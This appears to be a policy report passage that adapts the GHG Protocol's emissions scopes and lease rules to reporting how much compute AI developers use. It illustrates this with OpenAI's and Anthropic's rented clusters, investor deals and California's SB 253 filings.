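GHG Protocol tells companies that want to start early not to net one statement against another. For example, a company that helped to build a wind farm would report the benefit in the impact statement, without subtracting it from its physical emissions. GHG Protocol reports strong support for this structure in preliminary feedback, but the detailed rules are still in development. The impact statement will probably be the hardest to audit, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the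 wind farm.

### The 15 categories of scope 3

The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard*, published in 2011, divides scope 3 into 15 categories. The first eight are upstream and relate to what a company buys: goods and services, capital goods, fuel and energy activities outside scopes 1 and 2, inbound transport, waste, business travel, commuting and assets it leases from others. The other seven are downstream and cover outbound transport, the processing, use and disposal of the company's products, assets it leases to others, franchises and investments. A revision now under way may add a sixteenth category for other activities in the value chain.

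Three of the categories are most relevant to compute. Category 1, purchased goods and services, covers the emissions from producing what a company buys. The bakery could ask its miller for measured data. If the miller has none, the bakery could multiply its spending on flour by an industry average of emissions per dollar. The spending method is easy but crude, because a rise in the price of flour raises the reported emissions even if the bakery buys the same number of sacks. GHG Protocol is considering whether to limit this method or phase it out.

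Category 8, upstream leased assets, holds the emissions from running assets that a company rents and leaves outside its boundary. The bakery's rented vans belong here under financial control. Under operational control the category is often nearly empty, because companies usually operate what they rent. (A cloud customer's emissions may fall in category 1 or category 8, depending on whether the contract is for a service or a lease.)

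Category 15, investments, includes a company's share of the emissions of businesses that it partly owns but does not control. Alder, the invented company that owns 40 percent of a steelworks under Birch's financial control, would list 1,600 of the plant's 4,000 tonnes here. Birch would report all 4,000 in its scopes 1 and 2. Both reports would count the same 1,600 tonnes, which is a problem only if someone adds the reports together.

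### From optional to 95 percent

Scope 3 can be far larger than the other two scopes. DHL Express Nordic, a logistics company, found that 98 percent of its emissions in Sweden came from transport firms it had hired. It reported 7,317 tonnes in scopes 1 and 2 combined and 327,634 in scope 3. It got the data by making each partner enter its vehicles, distances and fuel efficiency as part of the payment process.

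DHL chose to report scope 3 emissions. The 2004 standard lets companies pick which scope 3 activities to report, and WBCSD concedes that the figures may not compare well across companies. The 2011 standard requires companies to report all 15 categories and explain any omissions, but they can still follow only the 2004 standard.

The December 2025 draft would end that choice. Companies would have to report at least 95 percent of their required scope 3 emissions, meaning those inside the minimum boundary that GHG Protocol sets for each category. Most large disclosure programs already require scope 3, so many companies would see little change. The working group also wants a lighter rule under which small and medium-sized companies outside mandatory programs would report at least their three most relevant categories. The standards board had not reviewed that idea by the time of the draft.

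The draft sets separate 1 percent limits on exclusions from scopes 1 and 2, so a company could not use one scope's allowance in the other. The scope 2 limit was still under review. To claim an exclusion, a company would have to estimate its total emissions in that scope, by any method, then disclose and justify what it left out. GHG Protocol says it would allow exclusions because, if the rule required companies to report 100 percent of their emissions, an auditor who found one forgotten source, however small, would have to fail the whole report.

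A small percentage of a large total can still be a lot of emissions. If all of DHL's scope 3 emissions fell in the required part, a 5 percent exclusion would let it omit about 16,400 tonnes, more than twice its scope 1 and 2 emissions combined.

### Three lines for compute

The version below adapts the GHG Protocol's scopes to compute and has no official standing. It draws the boundary by research control, which is the power to decide which research jobs run on a machine.

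| Line | What the developer reports | Nearest scope |
|---|---|---|
| Owned compute | Machines it owns and runs | Scope 1 |
| Borrowed compute | Machines that others own, on which it decides what runs | Scope 2 |
| Outside compute | Work that others do for it or with its models, on machines where they decide what runs | Scope 3 |

To "run" chips here means to choose the jobs they process. A developer that keeps its own chips in a rented building reports them as owned compute, even if the landlord handles the power and cooling. If it sells the chips to an investment fund and leases them back, they become borrowed compute. The total of owned and borrowed compute stays the same, so a developer can't reduce it by changing who owns the chips.

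Whether compute is borrowed or outside depends on what a contractor is free to decide. Suppose a developer pays a research firm to test a training method. If the developer picks the experiments, it has research control over the firm's machines while those experiments run, and it reports the chip-hours as borrowed. If it asks only for an answer and the firm designs and schedules the experiments, the chip-hours are outside compute. Hosted inference, where a partner runs the developer's model to serve the partner's own customers, would usually be outside compute too.

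Adding scopes 1 and 2 across companies counts some emissions twice, because an electricity generator and its customer both report the same tonne. Owned and borrowed compute can be added across developers without this problem, since only one company has research control over a given block of chip-hours. Outside compute can still be counted twice, because the research firm may report the same experiments as its own.

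A regulator could deliberately reintroduce some double counting as a check. If cloud companies separately reported the chip-hours they sold to each developer, those figures should match the developers' borrowed compute, and any gap would be worth investigating. The regulator would have to leave the suppliers' figures out of any industry total to avoid counting the same compute twice, just as nobody should add a power station's scope 1 emissions to its customers' scope 2 emissions.

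### Contracted and used capacity

For borrowed compute, contracted capacity corresponds roughly to the market-based figure and used capacity to the location-based one. A developer that rents 6,000 chips for 30 days has contracted for 4.32 million chip-hours. If its jobs occupy the chips for only 3 million of those, it could accurately report either number. A regulator can use the contracted figure to see how much research the developer could have done and the used figure to put an upper limit on how much it did.

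The parallel is loose because a company can lower its market-based emissions by signing a contract, but a developer can't lower the compute it has already used that way. Contracted capacity usually exceeds use, though use can be higher if a developer borrows chips informally from a partner. Neither figure requires averaging, as grid emissions do, because a scheduler records which machine ran each job.

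The dispute over hourly matching of electricity also applies to compute. Ten thousand chips running for nine days and a thousand chips running for ninety both do 2.16 million chip-hours of work. Both developers would report the same quarterly total, even though the first ran its research ten times as fast, and speed is one of outsiders' main worries. Reporting rules should therefore require figures for the busiest day or week as well as the total. This should cost developers less than hourly matching costs electricity buyers, since cloud companies already track chip use by the hour.

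The ban on netting also applies to compute. Subtracting idle hours from a developer's contracted capacity, or failed experiments from its compute use, would make it unclear what the figure measures. An equivalent of the impact statement would estimate how much the compute accelerated research. This estimate would be useful, but developers would have to report it separately because it depends on a guess about what people would have achieved without the AI systems.

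### Where the comparison strains

A megawatt-hour of electricity is the same whichever supplier sells it, and buyer and seller can read the amount from the same meter. Rented compute is less uniform. A thousand H100s with fast links between them can train a large model together, while the same thousand spread across ten cities may be good only for many small jobs. Converting to H100-equivalents corrects for chip speed but not for the links. Reports of rented compute should therefore include the chip type and the size of the largest connected cluster.

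Sellers also measure compute in different ways. Some rent out whole machines by the hour. Others charge per token, the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, and don't tell the customer how many chips they used. A contractor may quote only a price for a finished study. In the last two cases, the developer needs a factor to convert tokens or price into compute, and a factor based on price would have the same defect as the bakery's estimate from its spending on flour.

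The most serious difference is that the seller of compute may not know which jobs were research. An auditor could check the total amount of rented compute against the cloud company's invoices, but would have to rely on the developer's own job records for the research share. The total is therefore more reliable than the research share, and a report should show the two separately.

### Which lines should be mandatory

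Developers should have to report both owned and borrowed compute. If they had to report only owned compute, Developer B, which rents all of its chips, would again report zero. They should keep the two on separate lines, since an auditor would check owned compute against purchase records and borrowed compute against invoices.

Outside compute is harder to handle and shouldn't be treated as a single item. A developer should have to report the compute used in experiments it pays for, though it could give estimates. Otherwise, a developer near a reporting threshold could hire contractors to do its research and, like DHL, have nearly everything in the category it may omit. Critics usually object that contractors won't share the data, but DHL got its data by tying it to payment, and an AI developer could write the same condition into its contracts.

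Reporting should stay voluntary for work that unrelated customers do with a developer's models. The developer often can't tell what the work is for, and it isn't the developer's research. This leaves a gap if a close partner uses an unreleased model to do AI research on its own machines. A regulator could narrow the gap by asking the developer to name such partners and then asking the partners for their own compute figures.

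The exclusion limits need more care than the choice of lines. A developer that runs 100,000 H100s all year uses 876 million chip-hours. One percent of that is 8.76 million, more than Developer A used for a whole month of research in the earlier example. GHG Protocol's draft also lets companies choose which sources to omit, and a developer with the same freedom could omit its most sensitive project. A compute rule should cap exclusions in chip-hours and bar developers from excluding any machine on which an AI system ran research.

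## Clusters rented from cloud companies

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. For developers like these, a reporting rule that handles rentals badly gets most of the total wrong.

### How developers rent

Rental contracts differ in how much capacity the customer commits to and how much of the hardware it has to itself. With on-demand capacity, the customer starts machines when it needs them, pays by the hour and uses whichever machines the cloud company assigns. With reserved capacity, the customer commits to a set quantity for a fixed period, often several years. A large developer may also rent a whole data center, so that no other customer uses the chips.

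OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it rents. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from that capacity by assuming a mix of chips for each year.

| End of year | Rented capacity | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 400,000 H100-equivalents |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.7 million H100-equivalents |

Capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled each year while compute roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more work per watt. A regulator that collected only power capacity would miss part of the growth. Epoch AI also made a rough check using OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025, which was $16 billion according to media reports. At plausible prices per chip-hour, that buys a broadly similar amount of compute.

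These are stocks at the end of each year, and multiplying them by the hours in a year overstates the work done. If OpenAI had run 1.7 million H100-equivalents throughout 2025, it would have done 14.9 billion chip-hours. If its stock instead grew evenly from 400,000 to 1.7 million, it averaged 1.05 million and could have done at most about 9.2 billion chip-hours. Under GHG Protocol (2022), a company that leases an asset for part of a year already counts only that part in its emissions.

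Much of Anthropic's compute is at Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic rents more from Amazon and Google elsewhere. In 2026 it also agreed to rent from a competing developer, xAI (now part of SpaceX). It is taking all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for the two together.

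Colossus 1 can supply 216 million chip-hours in 30 days. Under an ownership rule, xAI would report all of them, even though Anthropic was using the cluster. This would be worse than a false zero in Anthropic's report alone, because a regulator would also attribute a large research capacity to xAI.

A company can rent out compute and rent it from others at the same time. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta owned more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, but it has also signed large deals to rent compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI. Anthropic may eventually own more of the compute it uses. It announced a $50 billion plan in 2025 for data centers in Texas and New York but still rents capacity from the largest cloud companies, according to SMARTmania's *Anthropic varuje před vlastním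 vstupem na burzu*, a Czech report on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing.

Some arrangements have three or more layers. For example, a property company may own the building, a cloud company may own the chips, and a developer may run the jobs. These companies depend on each other for things that none of them controls alone. Raimonde, in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, describes a data center campus in New Mexico meant to supply computing power to OpenAI. Oracle had to secure the electricity, and it cited force majeure (a contract clause for events outside a party's control) after regulatory setbacks and opposition from environmental groups.

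### When a rental is a lease

Emissions rules treat a rented asset differently depending on whether the contract is a lease or a service. The international accounting standard IFRS 16 and its US counterpart, ASC 842, define a lease in nearly the same way. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group Subgroup 2, Meeting #14* (2026), a set of slides for the experts revising its rules, gives the two conditions for a lease. The customer must be entitled to substantially all the economic benefits of using an identified asset and have the right to direct its use. If either condition isn't met, the contract is a service.

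On-demand capacity is a service because the contract doesn't identify a machine. The customer asks for eight H100s and the cloud company supplies any eight that are free.

A contract for reserved capacity may or may not be a lease under IFRS 16. Even if the contract lists particular machines, they don't count as identified assets if the supplier can readily swap them for others and would benefit from doing so. This is often true of cloud companies, since moving customers between machines helps them use idle capacity. Replacing a failed chip doesn't count as a swap. A share of a larger cluster's capacity usually isn't an identified asset either, but a particular hall or row of racks can be.

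The case for calling a contract a lease is strongest when it covers a whole dedicated site. Anthropic is renting all of Colossus 1 and presumably decides what its chips do, so both conditions for a lease look likely to hold. The contract could still be a service if it allows xAI to supply the same capacity from another site. For Colossus 2, the classification depends on whether Anthropic gets particular halls or only an agreed amount of computing.

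Large technology companies classify many of their data center contracts as leases. Rambler's *Ущерб экологии от работы ИИ-компаний назвали колоссальным* relays a Reuters finding that US technology giants had about $1 trillion of data center lease commitments that were not yet in their accounts, nearly four times the $285 billion that were. The figure is second-hand, and it covers companies that rent data centers and may then rent out the chips inside them. A company generally records a lease once it can use the asset, so a contract for an unfinished building stays off the balance sheet. This omits no operating emissions, because an unfinished data center runs no chips. But if the figure is roughly right, emissions rules for leases will soon affect several times as much capacity as they do now.

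### The current rules for leased assets

The current rules, in Appendix F of the Corporate Standard, rely on an older distinction between a finance lease, which gives the tenant most of the risks and rewards of ownership, and an operating lease, which is an ordinary rental. According to Deloitte's *7.3 Lessee Accounting for Emissions From Leased Assets*, a tenant with a finance lease counts the asset's emissions in scopes 1 and 2 under every approach. A tenant with an operating lease does so only under the operational control approach, and otherwise lists them in category 8 of scope 3.

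Suppose a developer rents a cluster of 10,000 chips under an operating lease from the cloud company that owns it. The cluster uses 100,000 megawatt-hours of grid electricity a year, and the grid emits 0.4 tonnes of greenhouse gases per megawatt-hour, so the cluster causes 40,000 tonnes of emissions a year.

The cloud company and the developer each choose their own approach. If the developer uses financial control and the cloud company uses operational control, both report the 40,000 tonnes of emissions in scope 3, and neither reports them in scope 2. If they swap approaches, both report them in scope 2.

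Appendix F also lets a tenant argue that it does not have operational control of an asset held under an operating lease, if it explains why. A developer could make that argument about nearly any cluster in a data center that a cloud company runs.

The short working lives of chips expose another weakness. US accounting guidance allows companies to classify a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least 75 percent of the asset's remaining economic life. For chips expected to last six years, a five-year contract meets this threshold and a four-year contract doesn't. On this test alone, a developer that uses financial control could move the whole cluster from scope 2 to scope 3 by signing for four years instead of five.

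### Three options for the revision

GHG Protocol intends to replace these rules. A task force of six volunteers prepared the proposals, and the full working group discussed three of them on July 16, 2026:

- Under Option A, a company that records the asset on its balance sheet reports the emissions in scopes 1 and 2. A company that does not record it reports them in scope 3.
- Under Option B, the company with the right to use the asset reports the emissions in scopes 1 and 2, whatever the balance sheet shows.
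- Option C follows the company's consolidation approach. Companies that use financial control apply Option A, and those that use operational control apply Option B.

For a tenant, Options A and B usually give the same result, because a right of use normally puts a lease on the tenant's balance sheet. They differ for leases that accounting rules exempt, mainly leases of up to 12 months and leases of low-value items such as office equipment. A chip cluster is not low-value, but developers can rent one for less than a year.

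Options A and B also differ for the landlord. Under an operating lease, the tenant records its right to use the chips, while the landlord normally keeps the chips themselves on its balance sheet. If GHG Protocol applied Option A literally, both could report the same 40,000 tonnes in scope 2. Under Option B, only the tenant would report them.

Those who favored alignment with financial accounting argued that it would make emissions figures easier to produce and compare. One member objected that alignment should not take priority where it undermines the purposes of emissions accounting. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes Full TWG, Meeting #7* (2026), several members also worried that assets on short leases would drop out of scopes 1 and 2 even when the tenant ran them exactly as it would under long leases. One example in the slides is a company that runs a permanent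 fleet of vehicles on many short-term leases.

Option C comes closest to current practice and to the advice of technical staff at the International Sustainability Standards Board, but it would let companies choose the approach that makes their emissions look better. Another proposal, Option A+, would have had tenants bring exempt leases back into scopes 1 and 2 where a fair picture required it. GHG Protocol dropped Option A+ because it would add another assessment for tenants, although it had received more support than Option C.

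The working group has not settled on any of the three options. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes Full TWG, Meeting #8* (2026) also includes the answers to a follow-up survey and the results of a second poll on August 4, in which members ranked the options.

| | July 16 meeting | July, with survey | Ranked first in August | Ranked last in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 13 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
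| Option B | 9 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Option C | 12 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Abstained | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

No option had the support of a third of the 42 members who took part in the July meeting. Option C led after the survey raised the number of participants to 49. When members ranked the options in August, more of them put Option C last than put either of the others last. Option B, which had earlier received the fewest votes, received the most first-place rankings. Fewer members voted in August, so the change may reflect who attended. The task force planned to bring a final proposal to the group in the autumn.

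### One cluster under each rule

The table shows where the developer would report the cluster's emissions under three kinds of contract. The three-year contract is an operating lease, and the developer does not dispute that it has operational control of what it leases.

| Rule | Three-year lease | Nine-month lease | On-demand service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix F, financial control | Scope 3 | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |
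| Appendix F, operational control | Scope 2 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
| Option A | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |
| Option B | Scope 2 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
| Option C, financial control | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |
| Option C, operational control | Scope 2 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |

The developer could run the same experiments under all three contracts. If the test were research control, meaning the power to decide which research jobs run on a machine, the cluster would count as borrowed compute in every case. If a regulator copied the emissions rules literally, a developer's main research compute would often fall in scope 3, which also covers business flights and employees' commutes.

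One working group member objected that a company can lower its reported scope 1 and 2 emissions by leasing assets instead of owning them, even though actual emissions stay the same. GHG Protocol's staff acknowledged this as a disadvantage of rules that rely heavily on the balance sheet, such as Option A. The emissions would usually still appear in scope 3, but several members doubted that this gives enough transparency when the amounts are large.

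The objection is stronger for compute because a developer can move many of its jobs between clusters and sign short contracts with several cloud companies, while a manufacturer can't easily replace its factory with a series of short rentals. Accounting rules partly limit this by including in a lease's length any renewal periods that the tenant is reasonably certain to use, so a one-year contract with an attractive renewal right may count as a long lease. Separate contracts with different suppliers would be harder to catch.

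Two other parts of the revision would make the gap easier to see. In the combined July count, 29 of 49 members fully supported the separate figure for emissions that a company controls operationally but not financially, and 38 of 47 supported recommending that companies publish a comparison of what falls inside each boundary. A developer that did so would have to show that its rented clusters were inside one boundary and outside the other. Both provisions are recommendations, so the developers with the most to hide could ignore them.

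### Who controls the site's energy

One member asked in July whether the right of use includes the ability to improve energy efficiency or influence the choice of energy supply. In a rented data center, the right often does not include either, because the cloud company buys the electricity and runs the cooling.

The cloud company may therefore have operational control under the GHG Protocol's draft definition, even though the developer has research control of the same chips. The developer would then report the cluster's emissions in scope 3, even under the operational control approach, which normally covers rentals.

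The three options also leave out part of the electricity. They cover emissions from using the leased asset itself, but not from building-level activities or services that the landlord manages. If 80,000 of the cluster's 100,000 megawatt-hours power the chips and 20,000 go to cooling and other building services, a developer with the right of use would report 32,000 tonnes for the chips. Later rules would have to assign the other 8,000 tonnes. Once the working group has chosen its main approach, the task force will examine services that landlords provide.

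The tenant sometimes has more influence over its energy supply than this suggests. SMARTmania reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, data centers in some regions where the company has contracted compute rely on dedicated on-site gas plants. In September 2026, Anthropic also reportedly signed a $3.4 billion deal with a Texas company to power data centers with gas-fired engines, according to Grist's *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*. If a cloud company controls such engines, the emissions from burning the gas belong in that company's scope 1, and the developer is buying electricity. If Anthropic controls them, the emissions could enter its own scope 1, even at a site it rents, though the number of chip-hours would be the same.

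### How landlords and tenants report now

According to working group members, landlords in some industries and countries mostly use operational control and report emissions from leased assets in their scope 3. Those emissions are then reported in scopes 1 and 2 only if the tenant reports them there.

The EU's draft sustainability reporting rules are firmer. A tenant reports the impacts of using a leased asset as part of its own operations during the lease, and the landlord reports them as part of its downstream value chain. In the draft's example of a leased factory, the tenant causes the pollution and uses the energy. Applied to a dedicated cluster, the rule would count the developer's use of the chips as part of the developer's own operations, much as research control does.

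A separate EU law on energy efficiency instead requires the owners and operators of data centers to report on a site's energy performance if its computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. This makes sense because the operator can read the meters and may have many tenants. Together, the two laws suggest that, for compute, a site's operator could report how many chips it houses and who rents them, and each tenant could report what it ran.

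A cloud company's existing emissions report can't replace the tenant's own. Google and Microsoft publish company-wide totals, which Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) compares to a restaurant receipt that isn't itemized. Eric Masanet, who studies data center emissions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told the program that few if any technology companies report AI separately. Outsiders often can't tell whether a data center is running AI or streaming films.

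### A test for rented compute

Like the accounting definition of a lease, research control depends on who can direct the use of the machines, but it doesn't require an identified asset. That requirement helps accountants decide whether a company has acquired something that belongs on its balance sheet, and has little to do with whether the company did research. A month of experiments on whichever H100s were free is as much the developer's work as a month on specific machines identified in its contract.

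Without the requirement, a regulator needs another way to distinguish renting a machine from buying a finished service. It could ask who supplies the program. If the developer supplies the code that runs on the chips, it is borrowing compute, even if it rents them for only an hour. If it only sends requests to software that another company runs, the work counts as outside compute.

Whether an asset is identified or reserved does matter for figures on the stock of compute. An on-demand customer can't be sure of getting the same number of chips tomorrow, so its stock figure should include only capacity that a supplier has promised to keep available. Its figure for work done should include every chip-hour it used, on demand or not. The stock should also leave out chips that aren't running yet. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months from the delivery of hardware until customers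 were paying for it, and by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks. During that time, a developer may have a contract for chips that can't yet run jobs.

Chains of leases are simpler for compute than for emissions. An asset's owner, the company that leases it and the company that uses it may all influence how much energy it uses. One working group member asked how to divide emissions among the three, and GHG Protocol left the question to the task force. For compute, the regulator can start with the company that chooses the jobs and ignore the companies that own or sublet the building and the chips, however many there are. This holds even if one of those companies also owns shares in the developer, unless it uses its stake to choose the jobs.

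The regulator can still use the rest of the chain to check the tenant's figure against its suppliers' records. This is easy when the tenant rents a whole site, such as Colossus 1, because the tenant's figure can't exceed the site's total capacity. If the tenant rents on-demand capacity spread over many sites, the regulator would have to rely on billing records.

### The first filings in California

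A California law, SB 253, may show how AI developers draw their emissions boundaries. It required US companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their scope 1 and 2 emissions by November 10, 2026. According to Marketplace, the roughly 2,500 firms covered include the big AI companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic had not published a carbon report before. In August, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs* (2026) also found no emissions figures or sustainability reports from either company.

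The regulator, the California Air Resources Board, plans to publish the filings in early February 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces human rights complaint over climate emissions*. Until then, the public can't see whether OpenAI and Anthropic filed figures or which boundary they used.

Anthropic may not have had to file. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Foundational SB 253 And SB 261 Regulation* (2026) explains that the revenue test uses the lower of a company's last two fiscal years. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of about $9 billion at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold in 2025. That implies a rate of about $0.9 billion at the start of 2025, so its 2024 revenue was probably below $1 billion. Anthropic still warns in its stock market filings that dealing with climate disclosure laws in California, the EU and the UK could take "significant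 time and resources", Grist reports.

A covered company may also have filed without giving any figures. According to Proskauer's *California's Climate Disclosure Regulations Take Effect* (2026), companies that were neither collecting scope 1 and 2 data in December 2024 nor planning to can submit a signed explanation instead. The regulator will publish these explanations too, according to Legal 500's *SB 253 Is Official* (2026), so the February release should at least show which developers submitted them.

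For companies that do report figures, the choice of boundary could matter more than the amount of electricity they use. California expects reports to follow the Corporate Standard, as Bracewell's *CARB Refines Corporate GHG Reporting Program In Latest Public Workshop* (2026) explains, and the standard still allows all three consolidation approaches. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of rented capacity ran at full power for a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it would cause about 6.7 million tonnes of emissions. The real figure for 2025 would be lower because much of the capacity arrived during the year. The standard would let OpenAI report either most of that actual figure in scope 2, under operational control, or little more than the emissions from its offices, under financial control with ordinary rentals.

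Emissions that fall in scope 3 may now stay out of California's reports altogether. On November 9, the day before the deadline, a federal appeals court ruled on business groups' challenge to the law. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that the court let scope 1 and 2 reporting go ahead but found that compulsory scope 3 reporting, due to start in 2027, probably violates the constitutional right to free speech. The judges saw scope 1 and 2 figures as facts about a company's own operations and transactions, and considered the emissions of suppliers, customers and other independent parties too remote from those operations and transactions. The ruling is preliminary, and further appeals are possible.

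A US law on compute could face the same challenge. It would probably be easier to defend if it defined computing on rented clusters as the developer's own activity, since the developer chooses the jobs, than if it copied the lease rules and placed those clusters in scope 3. Even that definition might not satisfy every judge. One member of the three-judge panel would have blocked the scope 1 and 2 requirements as well, because he did not accept that emissions figures become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. The same argument could be made against requiring a developer to report compute on chips it owns.

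## Compute supplied by investors

Some of the cloud companies that rent machines to OpenAI and Anthropic also own shares in them and sell access to their models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes how Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and, like Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it. A reporting rule has to separate three relations that these deals mix:

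- An investor may own part of the developer. This can give the investor a percentage of the developer's compute under equity share, but gives it nothing under either control approach unless it also controls the developer.
- It may sell the developer compute. The machines are then the developer's borrowed compute if the developer chooses the jobs, whether or not the seller owns shares.
- It may use the developer's models, or let its customers use them. The developer doesn't choose those jobs, so they are outside compute at most.

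### The current deals

Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Jacobs's *Microsoft now owns 27% of OpenAI* reports that OpenAI also pledged to spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's stake has probably shrunk since. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft watched OpenAI collect 110 billion dollars*, OpenAI later raised up to $110 billion at a $730 billion valuation, without Microsoft taking part. If OpenAI issued new shares for the whole amount, Microsoft's stake would have fallen to about 23 percent.

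Directions on Microsoft (2026) puts Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI at $50 billion and reports that OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Windows Central gives $30 billion for Amazon and $50 billion for SoftBank, possibly because it swapped the two figures. Nvidia invested $30 billion. It mainly sells chips, which reach OpenAI largely through the cloud companies that buy them.

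Anthropic's commitments are spread more evenly. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* cites the prospectus and reports that they cover seven to ten years. Amazon did not disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owns, but Fortune (2026) cited estimates in the mid-to-high teens. Microsoft and Nvidia announced in November 2025 that they would invest up to $15 billion between them, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*, a Bulgarian report that relays Reuters.

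| Developer | Investor | Stake or investment | Compute commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025 | $250 billion |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $50 billion planned | $38 billion contract, plus 2 gigawatts planned |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | $30 billion | Chips, mostly through cloud companies |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $13 billion, up to $20 billion more | At least $110 billion |
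| Anthropic | Google | Up to $40 billion | About $114.5 billion |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Up to $15 billion jointly with Nvidia | $44.9 billion |
| Anthropic | Nvidia | Up to $15 billion jointly with Microsoft | Chips, mostly through cloud companies |

The $38 billion contract with Amazon comes from HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

### Cash, credits and shares

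An investor can pay for its stake in cash or in credits for its own cloud service, and the headline amount does not show which. The terms of Amazon's investment in Anthropic are unusually detailed. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes $8 billion of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), now converting to non-voting preferred shares. Amazon's quarterly report also lists a credit facility (an agreement to lend) that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. According to Augment Pulse, the further $20 billion depends on commercial milestones.

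OpenAI appears to pay Microsoft money for at least part of the compute it uses. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026 and was still owed $7.2 billion when the quarter ended. The revenue combines cloud fees with a share of OpenAI's sales, and outsiders don't know the split, so they can't convert the revenue into chip-hours.

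Suppose an investor puts $5 billion in cash into a developer and receives $5 billion back in cloud fees. The net payment between them is zero, although the developer has used $5 billion worth of compute. If the investor had paid in cloud credits instead, an auditor might have no cash payment to trace. A regulator should ask for chip-hours in both cases, and the cloud company should keep usage records for compute bought with credits just as it does for compute bought with cash.

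The commitments are also a poor guide to current compute use. Anthropic has promised Amazon, Google and Microsoft a total of about $269 billion, but it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Many of its agreements require payment whether or not it uses the capacity, so it may have paid for more compute than it used.

### What a stake counts for

Microsoft has a larger stake in OpenAI than the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, but the Foundation controls the company with 26 percent. Microsoft would therefore count none of OpenAI's compute under financial or operational control, but under equity share it would count a percentage equal to its stake. Barchart's *OpenAI Lists Dependence on Microsoft as a ‘Risk’* notes that Microsoft accounts for its stake using the equity method, adding its share of OpenAI's profits or losses to its own accounts. Companies generally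 use this method when they have significant influence over a business but do not control it.

Amazon's position in Anthropic is less clear. Its shares from the convertible notes carry no votes, and $12.3 billion of its gains in the first quarter of 2026 came from revaluing its holdings upward after a funding round. If Amazon lacks significant influence, it would count none of Anthropic's compute, even under the equity share approach. Amazon does not seem to control Anthropic, since the company's seven founders will together direct 50.1 percent of the votes on key matters and an independent body elects most of the board.

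It also matters which company owns a stake in the other. Suppose a cloud company owns 100,000 H100s, rents 10,000 of them to Developer B and buys 20 percent of B. The purchase gives B no claim on the other 90,000 chips, because B owns no part of the cloud company. Under research control, B reports 10,000 chips of borrowed compute both before and after the purchase.

A regulator could still get a wrong total by mixing rules. If the cloud company reported all 100,000 chips as their owner and then added 20 percent of B's 10,000, it would report 102,000 chips when only 100,000 exist. Applying equity share strictly to both companies would leave B's research out of the cloud company's report, because B's ordinary rentals would fall outside B's boundary and the cloud company would add 20 percent of zero.

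GHG Protocol plans to drop the equity share approach, but it may last longer in Europe. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Full TWG Meeting #7* (2026) notes that the EU plans to allow all three approaches in its revised climate disclosure standard. For compute, an investor's percentage share could be useful to someone studying who profits from AI research, but it should not count toward any total of research done.

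### Hosted inference

With hosted inference, a company that already uses Azure, such as a bank, can send requests to an OpenAI model through it. Microsoft runs the model on its own machines, and OpenAI need not handle the requests.

Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic made 47 percent of its 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic paid the two companies roughly $351 million in distribution fees, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales.

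Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding hosted inference. Epoch AI considers it debatable whether the excluded compute is OpenAI's, because OpenAI shared in some of the revenue but did not have operational control of the machines. Adding the machines on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models might raise the total by around 25 percent, with 50 percent as an upper bound.

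| What the total includes | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's rented compute | 1.7 million |
| With hosted inference, central estimate | About 2.1 million |
| With hosted inference, upper bound | About 2.6 million |

Epoch AI inferred the addition from OpenAI's revenue and how OpenAI divides its compute, because Microsoft has not published a chip count. The range is too wide to be a sound basis for a reporting threshold. For Anthropic, the addition would also be roughly 25 percent.

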